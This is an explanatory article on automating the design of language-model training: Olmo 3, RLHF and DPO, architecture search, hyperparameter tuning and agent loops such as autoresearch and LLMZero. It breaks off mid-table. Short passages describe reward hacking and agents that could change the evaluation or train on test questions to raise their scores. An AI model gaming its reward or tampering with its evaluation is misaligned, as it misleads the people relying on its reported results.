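# Automating the design of AI training: AutoML, AI feedback and synthetic data

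## How a language model is trained and which choices can be automated

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. A training algorithm adjusts these numbers a little at a time to reduce a measured error on examples. The training configuration is everything that developers fix for a training run: the architecture (the shape of the network), the data (the examples), the objective (the measure of error) and the hyperparameters (settings that the network does not learn from data, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments).

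For a long time, people made these choices through experience and trial and error. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, leaves some of them to algorithms that search for good architectures and settings. Language models let developers automate more, because a model can write training examples, compare answers and even run experiments.

The easiest way to see which choices can be automated is to follow one model from start to finish. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, the code and the saved copies of the model from every stage. Few developers release this much. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 selected releases, of which only 14 came with substantial access to training code and data resources. Olmo 3's versions, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters,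 are small compared with the leading commercial systems, but its training stages follow a common order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for another open model.

### From web pages to a base model

The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut the collection to 9.7 billion. One small classifier then sorted the pages by topic, and another scored their quality. The team defined quality by example, using question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations as examples of good writing and a sample of ordinary web text as examples of bad writing.

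The next step is to choose the data mixture, which is the share of each source in the final corpus. Olmo 3's corpus has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code, and the rest from mathematics and encyclopedias.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict this text. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss (the error to reduce) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives only 0.11. The algorithm averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower it, and takes a step scaled by the learning rate. If the learning rate is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small, the run wastes computing time. For the 7-billion-parameter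 model, the team used batches of 4 million tokens and a learning rate that rose to 0.0003 and then slowly fell to a tenth of that. The larger model got twice the batch size and twice the peak learning rate. The team called the higher rate unintuitive for a larger model and gave the larger batch as a partial explanation. Because such settings interact, nobody can safely tune them one by one.

The designers fix the architecture before training begins. Olmo 3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each token can draw on earlier ones. To save computation, the designers limited three out of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Two shorter stages complete the base model's training. The first uses 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The second uses another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, and includes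 long documents.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using comparatively little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the number used in pre-training.

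The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on prompts paired with example answers, using the same next-token loss, applied to the answer. Developers must choose the prompts, the source of the answers, the number of passes and a new learning rate. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team assembled about 2.3 million examples and trained on them twice. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and chose among the resulting models partly by asking them informal questions.

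Example answers show a model what to imitate, but not which of two passable answers is better. Preference labels provide that information by recording which answer a rater judged better. The classic way to use these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

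### RLHF step by step

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers to produce the starting model.

The contractors then ranked answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine, and put them in order of preference. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields many preference labels. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model altered to output one number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. Its loss for a pair is

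loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other)

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid of the difference is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the scores been the other way round, σ(−1) would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction that the rater chose, and pushes hardest where the reward model had the order wrong. Only differences count: adding ten to every score changes nothing.

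In the last step, the model being trained, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the judgement of the 40 contractors influenced this step only through the reward model.

That is also the weak point. The reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and a policy under pressure to raise its score can drift towards answers of a quite different kind, where the score is no longer a good guide. Raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure is known as reward hacking. As a restraint, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

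reward used = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so the penalty is usually called the "KL penalty". Its coefficient, β, is another hyperparameter, for which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a value of 0.05. With that value, if an answer scores 2.0 and has become about 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 10, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward used is 1.5. An answer of 200 tokens reaches that ratio when each token becomes about 5% more probable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's output near the samples on which the reward model trained. *Unpacking DPO and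 PPO* found that a lower β of 0.0325 worked better with a larger reward model.

The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on about 72% of the time. This disagreement limited how good the scores could be, and the preferences the models learned depended on whom OpenAI had hired and what instructions they had received.

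### Newer methods and checkable answers

The Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO) at the preference stage instead of a separate reward model. DPO keeps the log-sigmoid loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. This makes the restraint on moving away from the starting model part of the loss. The team built each of the 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model from one answer by a strong model and one by a much weaker model of the same family. It labeled the strong model's answer as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

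Reinforcement learning followed, mostly on tasks where a program can check the result. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code it runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit it checks each constraint. The model being trained writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero, so the group provides no training signal and is dropped from the batch. Someone must therefore pick problems of suitable difficulty. For the smaller model, the team removed problems it already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

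Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty here and reported no instability or over-optimisation. This makes sense for mathematics, because comparing an answer with the correct one stays just as reliable however far the policy moves. It makes less obvious sense for general conversation, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. No checker exists for those, and a language model scored each answer between 0 and 1.

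### Evaluation

Developers test throughout and use the results to decide which of their earlier choices to keep. The test suite for Olmo 3's base model covers 43 tasks. A team that keeps choosing whatever scores best will gradually fit its model to its own tests, so the Olmo team also set aside four benchmarks and did not run them before release. A related danger is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The team removed post-training examples that matched at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question.

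Scores are also noisy. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, repeated runs of the same model varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), published RLHF results are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings. An automated procedure that tries hundreds of options and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore sometimes choose an option that scored well by chance.

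### Three kinds of automation

Some of these choices are numerical, and a search algorithm can make them. Developers specify the options and a way to score them, and the algorithm tries options and keeps the best. The Olmo team set much of its data mixture this way. It trained many 30-million-parameter proxy models (small models that take little compute to train and stand in for the large one), each on a different mixture. It then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture and used it to find the mixture with the best predicted score. People still defined the sources and the score, which was the average error on reference answers to a set of test tasks. They also limited how often any source could repeat, and they fixed code at a quarter of the total while tuning the blend of programming languages.

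In other cases, a model supplies data or judgements that would otherwise come from people. Other developers' models wrote the reasoning and answers for Olmo 3's fine-tuning, and another model screened PDFs for private information. A model can also provide the kind of preference labels that contractors gave for InstructGPT. People still choose the model, its instructions and the rule for discarding output. That rule needs thought because the answers also reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. The Olmo team deleted examples that named other AI developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

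An agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, takes over a larger piece of work. Given a goal, it plans an experiment, writes the code, starts the run, reads the results and decides what to try next. People did this work in the Olmo project, where they compared 25 data sources for mathematics alone in 80 short trial runs and kept five. When an agent does it, people still set the task, the tools, the computing budget and the final test. They have to keep the agent from accessing the test, because training on the test questions is the quickest way to a high score. An agent may also use a search algorithm or another model's data, so one project can combine all of these methods.

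People still have to choose the objective and the test, and neither is easy to get right. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. A search algorithm given the training objective would have optimised helpfulness, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed the mismatch.

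### Why developers automate

One reason to automate these choices is the expert time they take. Olmo 3 has more than sixty authors. Training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues assume. These figures exclude the research that produced the training recipe. Theory offers little help in post-training, so the team ran each stage several times with different settings, and in reinforcement learning it could not test every combination of data and method. Human labels also take a lot of work. OpenAI had to screen and train its contractors, write detailed instructions for each task and answer questions in a shared chat room, and a new task or a change of policy may require new labels.

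The other reason is that human text is finite. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) puts the stock of public human-written text fit for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It projects that language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. Olmo 3's corpus is only 2% of the central estimate, but some kinds of text run short much earlier. The Olmo team had 34 billion tokens of good mathematical web pages and wanted 152 billion, so it repeated them between four and five times on average. Repetition soon stops helping. The underlying paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, since revised) names synthetic data, text that a model produces, as one way past the limit, though repeatedly training on such text risks a loss of quality or variety known as model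 collapse.

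## Neural architecture search and automatic hyperparameter tuning

Researchers used search algorithms to choose hyperparameters for neural networks long before language models could write training data. Most early methods tuned a fixed list of numbers, which does not suit architectures well because one network may have 6 layers and another 40. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by training one neural network to generate the design of another. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), their work started the modern wave of research on neural architecture search (NAS), the automatic design of network architectures.

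### A network that writes architectures

Zoph and Le, then at Google Brain, represented an architecture as a string of tokens, which a small network called the controller generated one at a time. For image recognition, the controller designed convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture to detect patterns. For each layer it chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 for each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). It assigned every option a probability, sampled one accordingly, and used the result as input to the next choice. It also chose which earlier layers would feed into the new one. Even without those connections, there are 64 possible versions of each layer, so a 15-layer network has 64^15, or about 10^27, possible forms.

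A program then built each network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It trained each network on 45,000 of the images for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and used another 5,000, the validation set, only to measure accuracy. The reward was the cube of the highest validation accuracy in the last five epochs.

Accuracy on the validation set gives no gradient for the controller to follow, since a filter height of 3 or 5 is a choice between separate options. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning rule:

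step = learning rate × (R − b) × gradient of log P(architecture)

Here P is the probability the controller gave the whole string, R is the reward, and b is a running average of earlier results. The gradient points in the direction that makes this string more probable. Suppose b is 0.73. A network with 92% accuracy gets a reward of 0.92³ = 0.78, so R − b is +0.05 and the controller becomes more likely to repeat those choices. A network with 85% accuracy gets 0.61, so R − b is −0.12 and the controller becomes less likely to repeat them. Subtracting the average works as it does in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Every choice in the string gets the same credit, including the poor choices in a good network, so the controller needs many examples to tell good choices from poor ones.

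The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). According to the survey, this took two weeks, which is 11,200 GPU-days, or about 30 years on a single processor.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. DenseNet, a leading hand-designed network, had an error rate of 3.74% in a version of similar design and 3.46% in a version with a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le did not use. Zoph and Le made some of the design choices themselves. They decided where to put two image-shrinking layers and had the controller design layers in blocks of three. After the search, they added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the network's error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%.

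In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, a unit that processes text one word at a time, for a small corpus called Penn Treebank. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a model with a perplexity of 62 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely words. The controller's best cells were also better than cells that Zoph and Le chose at random.

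### Cheaper searches

The next step was to reduce the compute needed for the search. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) had the controller design two small cells, which the researchers stacked to form the full network. It also replaced REINFORCE with PPO, the algorithm later used for InstructGPT. The search still took 450 GPUs three or four days, according to *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018). Most of that compute went into training each candidate from scratch, measuring it once and discarding its weights.

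ENAS, a method by Pham and colleagues, reuses trained weights across candidates. It starts from one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. Each operation at each position has a single set of weights, which every candidate that includes the operation uses and updates. The algorithm alternates between training the shared weights on candidates that the controller draws and training the controller on the validation scores that candidates get with those weights. At the end it retrains the best candidate from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over a thousand times less computation than earlier searches. The resulting network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, against 2.65% for the stacked-cell method.

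*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that searching with shared weights is not guaranteed to converge, and that no architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must also suit the others. The shared weights therefore give only a rough idea of which candidate would perform best after proper training.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Their method, differentiable architecture search, computes all the candidate operations at each connection and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable number α, and its share of the average is

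share of o = exp(α of o) ÷ sum of exp(α) over all operations

With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Because the output changes smoothly with α, the algorithm can calculate which way to move each α to lower the validation loss, just as ordinary training does for weights. It alternates between one update of the α values on validation data and one update of the weights on training data. Ideally it would train the weights fully before each α update, but that would require as much computation as the older methods, so it estimates the trained weights with a single training step. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch.

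DARTS reached an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10. Its four searches took 4 GPU-days in total, and choosing the best of the four took one more. Liu and colleagues compared this with 2,000 GPU-days for the stacked-cell method and 3,150 for an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters good architectures and keeps the best results.

### How much the search itself contributes

In two years, the compute needed for a search had fallen from thousands of GPU-days to a handful. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of the remaining method was necessary. They kept the shared weights but replaced the search algorithm with random sampling. For each batch of data, their program picked a random architecture from the DARTS search space and updated the weights it used. It then scored thousands of random architectures with the shared weights,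 and they retrained the best.

| Search method, over the DARTS search space | CIFAR-10 test error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search, as run by Liu and colleagues | 3.29% | 59.4 |

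Random search beat the published DARTS result on Penn Treebank by 0.2, but that margin means little. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), its score was 1.0 worse, at 56.5. On CIFAR-10, random search averaged 2.92% over six runs, so DARTS kept a small lead. The bottom row of the table shows how a weak comparison can make a new method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues had tried only 24 random architectures for CIFAR-10, whereas Li and Talwalkar's version with early stopping tried more than 700 by abandoning poor ones quickly, and took about twice the computing time.

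They also checked 12 papers that had introduced search methods at major conferences since 2018. None came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. All lacked the random seeds, and several also lacked the search code.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, offered an explanation for the strength of random search. They drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained each one fully. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%, so a search could improve little on a random choice. The training method mattered more. A set of techniques such as masking parts of images raised the accuracy of random architectures by over 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any of eight search methods over the average random architecture on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. On other datasets, some search methods did worse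 than the average random architecture.

This need not contradict Zoph and Le's finding that their controller beat random search over a space of about 6 × 10^16 recurrent cells. A search can help only if the space contains many bad options, and by 2018 researchers had put so much of their own knowledge into the design of the cell that almost any version worked. Much of the accuracy credited to automation therefore came from the researchers' design choices.

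Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, turned the criticism into a checklist. Researchers should release their code and seeds, run each method several times, test its components separately, and compare methods only when they share a search space and a training procedure. They should also compare each method with the average random architecture, to show how good the search space is, and with a random search given the same computing time, to show what the search method adds.

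Such comparisons take a lot of compute, so several groups have trained the candidates in advance. A researcher testing a search method can then look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it. NAS-Bench-101 covers 423,624 image-recognition architectures. Its creators trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, which produced over 5 million trained models, as *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625 architectures on three datasets, in a form that suits weight sharing, although *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) reports that only 6,466 of them are truly different. Training every architecture is practical only for small search spaces. The DARTS space has over 10^18 architectures, so another benchmark contains about 60,000 trained examples and a model that predicts the scores of the rest.

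### Tuning the other hyperparameters

Li and Talwalkar describe architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter tuning, and they took their random baselines from hyperparameter tuning. Random search repeatedly draws a value for each hyperparameter from a range that people specify and trains a model with those values, then keeps the best result.

A short calculation shows how many trials it needs. Call a combination of settings good if it belongs to the best 5% of those in the range. One random draw misses the good region with probability 0.95, and 60 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95^60 = 0.046. The chance that at least one lands there is therefore

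1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

or about 95%. The number of hyperparameters makes no difference to this sum. What it does not guarantee is that the best 5% are any good, since people may have chosen a poor range, or that noisy scores will reveal which trial was best. Random search also has an advantage over a regular grid. A grid of 64 trials over three hyperparameters tests only four values of each, while 64 random trials test 64 values of each, which helps when only one of the three matters much.

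Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero improvement. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 91%. The model predicts 91% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 90% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.08 points for A and 0.76 for B, so the algorithm tries B despite its lower predicted score. It then updates the model with the result and chooses again. Because each choice depends on earlier results, it is harder to run many trials at once. Li and Talwalkar add that a common version, based on Gaussian processes,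 generally suits only settings that vary continuously.

Successive halving saves computation inside the trials. It starts many short runs, drops the worst and gives the survivors more time. In its simplest form it drops half in each round, but Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping method, ASHA, kept the best quarter and trained them four times as long. The following example does the same with 64 settings:

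| Round | Settings still running | Trained up to | Epochs added in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 epoch | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 epochs | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 epochs | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 epochs | 48 |

The total is 208 epochs, whereas training all 64 settings to the end would take 4,096. However, a setting that improves slowly at first can be dropped too early. When Li and Talwalkar retrained four architectures from DARTS, the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600.

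Population-based training changes settings during a run. For example, 20 copies of a model might train side by side, each with its own learning rate. Every few thousand steps, the algorithm compares their validation scores. It replaces the weights and settings of the four worst copies with those of the four best, makes a small random change to the copied settings, such as raising or lowering the learning rate by 20%, and continues training. This produces a schedule of settings instead of fixed values. The process takes no longer than one run, but it needs the processors for 20. It also favours changes that improve the scores quickly. Lowering the learning rate early often gives an immediate gain but limits later progress, so the algorithm may lower it too soon.

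### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

All these methods need many training runs, which developers usually can't afford for a large language model. Sixty full runs of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model would cost $165 million and take nine years if done one after another. Successive halving, as in the table above, would still use as much computation as three full runs. Developers therefore tune small models and carry the settings over to large ones.

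The best learning rate usually changes with model size. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If training shifts the weights on those signals in a coordinated direction, the effects add up, so in a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes the output about 16 times as much. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. With Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into steps), μP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 16 in this case. It also rescales the starting weights and the final output. The best base learning rate for a narrow proxy model should then also be the best for a wide one, and copying it from one to the other is called muTransfer.

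*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training the large model. More recently, *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) found the best learning rate for a model with half a million parameters and confirmed that it was still the best for wider models.

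Recent studies question the theory behind muTransfer. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. For the rest of the run, weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, keeps the changes in wide and narrow models comparable. On this account, μP acts mainly like a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises, and a modified warm-up can largely replace it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points instead to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. μP gives this layer a much higher learning rate than the standard scheme does, and training becomes unstable if the rate is too low. Both explanations may be partly right. Until this is settled, it is sensible to test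 a transferred setting at several model sizes before a large run.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that researchers have extended muTransfer beyond changes in width to deeper models and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) trained a small model for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps and found that longer runs also needed a lower peak learning rate. It combines μP with a cube-root rule that halves the rate for a run eight times as long. The paper presents this as enough to set the rate for any width and length without more tuning, but a fourfold range of training lengths at one width is limited evidence for such a general claim.

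Developers can also fit a rule to the results of their own small runs. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 for a model with 10 million parameters, 0.002 for one with 80 million and 0.001 for one with 640 million. The rate halves each time the model grows eightfold, so the rule predicts 0.0005 at about 5 billion. The prediction holds only if the other settings follow the same pattern as in the small runs. For Olmo 3, whose batch size also changed, this rule would have given the larger model a lower rate than the smaller one, but the team chose a higher rate.

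### Learned update rules

Researchers can try to replace the formula that uses the learning rate instead of tuning the rate itself. VeLO, an optimiser that Google researchers presented in 2022, is a small neural network that takes in information about the gradients and outputs the change to each parameter, so the user does not have to choose a learning rate. Its developers trained it on a wide range of other training tasks. Hand-designed optimisers are still standard, and both *Block-Based Double Decoders* and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* use AdamW, a version of Adam.

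In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a computer discover the rule a reinforcement learning agent uses to update its behaviour and predictions. Many agents learned in many environments under a shared rule, and an outer training process adjusted the rule so that they learned better. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari video games, a standard benchmark. According to *Paper Notes* on the work (2026), it also transferred to game environments outside its training set, and a version trained on more varied environments did better still. The transfer is stronger evidence than the Atari result, because the first version was trained on Atari games. It is less clear that this is the best way to find such rules, because Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement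 Learning Algorithms?*, report a severe lack of comparisons between approaches, much as Li and Talwalkar did for architecture search.

### What AutoML contributes to language models

AutoML's most practical contribution to large language models in 2025 and 2026 is this use of small runs to choose settings for large ones. It helps developers choose learning rates and also data mixtures, which the Olmo team chose using proxy models.

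The original form of architecture search is harder to apply to language models, because repeating Zoph and Le's procedure at that scale would mean thousands of pre-training runs. The DARTS experiments used networks with about 3 million parameters, which take GPU-hours or days to train. The Olmo team instead started from the transformer and changed it by hand.

Language models are now used as search tools too. *LM-Searcher* (2025) writes an architecture as a row of numbers, each standing for one option in a list, and has a language model suggest promising rows. This common format lets one model search in different fields without special preparation for each. The search space is too large for the model to produce the best architecture directly, so the researchers trained it on smaller portions. The model still chooses from options that people listed. An agent that can edit the training code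 isn't limited to such a list, and researchers have begun to compare these agents with grid and random search.

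## Language-model agents that tune a training run

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a program in which a language-model agent tries to improve the training of a much smaller language model by rewriting the code.

### Autoresearch

The project has three files. The first contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The second contains the architecture, the optimiser and the hyperparameters, and the agent may change any of it. The third prepares the data. The agent may not edit that file, install software or change the evaluation (TechnTrek, 2026). Without such a rule, the agent could improve its score most easily by changing how the program calculates it.

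The agent repeatedly changes the code, trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures the loss on validation text. It builds on the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise returns to the previous version. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the project, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour. Garry's List points out that the fixed time lets the agent compare a new architecture with a new batch size on equal terms. The time limit also favours changes that reduce the loss within five minutes on one particular processor.

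The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of the validation text:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 2.5 nats per token, with tokens that average 4.8 bytes, gives 0.75 bits per byte. A model whose tokens average 4 bytes might have a lower loss of 2.2, but its result is worse, at 0.79, because it has to predict more tokens to cover the same text.

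Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and training became 11% faster. The "time to GPT-2", which is the time needed to train a model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The software company Apidog adds that the trial models had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and that a later round cut the time to 1.65 hours. For comparison, Karpathy's own changes had cut it from 3.04 hours to 2.76 in one week that winter.

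Some of the agent's improvements were repairs. It found that the attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, lacked a scaling factor, and that one set of parameters had no regularisation, which discourages large values. A search over learning rates and layer counts would not have found either problem.

### Hundreds of trials on one validation set

A loop that keeps every improvement will keep some by luck. Suppose that none of 700 changes had any effect and that the scores differed only through random noise. The first trial would still have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

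1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

so the loop would keep about six useless changes, each with a better score than the last. Karpathy's agent found about 20, which is far more than noise alone would produce in this simple model, but a few of them may still be worthless.

The agent also tests every change on the same text, so it can gradually fit the code to quirks of that text or of a small model trained for five minutes. Karpathy's test on the deeper model partly guards against this because it used a longer run and a different measure of success, and it is the best evidence that most of the gain is real. A stricter check would repeat each kept change with new random seeds, then score the final version once on text the agent had never used.

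### What kinds of changes agents find

Some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML. He replied that earlier neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and has access to the internet. The repairs the agent made support his claim. The 11% figure does not prove it, because random search over the ordinary hyperparameters might have found part of that gain in 700 runs. After the experience with DARTS, random search is the obvious baseline for comparison.

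The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least time, allows a rough comparison between agents and people. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, a period in which the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In four of the records, an AI agent shares credit with a person. One of these agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

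METR rated none of the four agent records as a deep idea or a breakthrough. But it rated recent human records similarly, and ideas it rated shallow or moderate account for roughly 21x of the 31x total speed-up. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. It is also unclear from the contest how many attempts failed, how much the human partners directed the work, or whether the winning ideas were already in the training data of the agents' models.

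Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the contest itself and released about 10,000 run logs. It found that the agents were very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One agent kept stopping, and another spent hours on the same few hyperparameters.

### LLMZero's tree of checkpoints

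Autoresearch starts every trial from scratch, but in *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an agent change the settings partway through a run. Their system, built at Amazon, tunes the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, where the best settings can shift as the policy changes.

LLMZero builds a tree. Each node is one phase of training, with its own settings and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from which it starts. A path from the root to a leaf is therefore a complete run in several phases, and two branches can share the same early training. To choose where to grow the tree, the program gives each branch a value:

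value = quality + 1.414 × √(ln(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to the branch)

Quality depends mainly on the validation scores in that branch, and the second term is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried. If the parent has had 8 visits, a branch with quality 0.6 and 5 visits gets 1.51, and a branch with quality 0.4 and 2 visits gets 1.84, so the program explores the second branch. It also starts a new run about once for every five times it continues an existing one, in case the first run was a poor one to build on.

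A language model, the proposer, then chooses the new settings. It receives the previous settings, a summary of the measurements and plots of the training curves, along with instructions to diagnose the run, suggest changes, pick a checkpoint and work out how long to train. Fang and colleagues added written explanations of each measurement, because even recent models confuse some of them. Every 15 minutes, a second agent, the early stopper, compares the current run with the best one and ends the current run if it has no realistic chance of doing better. It ended 62% of the phases early and saved an estimated 40–60% of the GPU time.

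### A chemistry run in five phases

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: chemistry, biomedical questions, music theory and general science. Each task had 5,000 examples for training, 500 for validation and 500 for the final test. People set the data and the reward in advance, though some later agents also choose these.

Temperature controls how varied the sampled answers are, and the clip range limits how far one update can move the policy.

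| Phase | What the proposer diagnosed | Main changes | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (standard settings) | Learning rate 0.00005, KL coefficient 0.001, temperature 1.0 | 29.2% |
| 2 | Too little exploration: rewards hardly varied | Wider clip range, rescaled rewards, temperature 0.85 | 31.0% |
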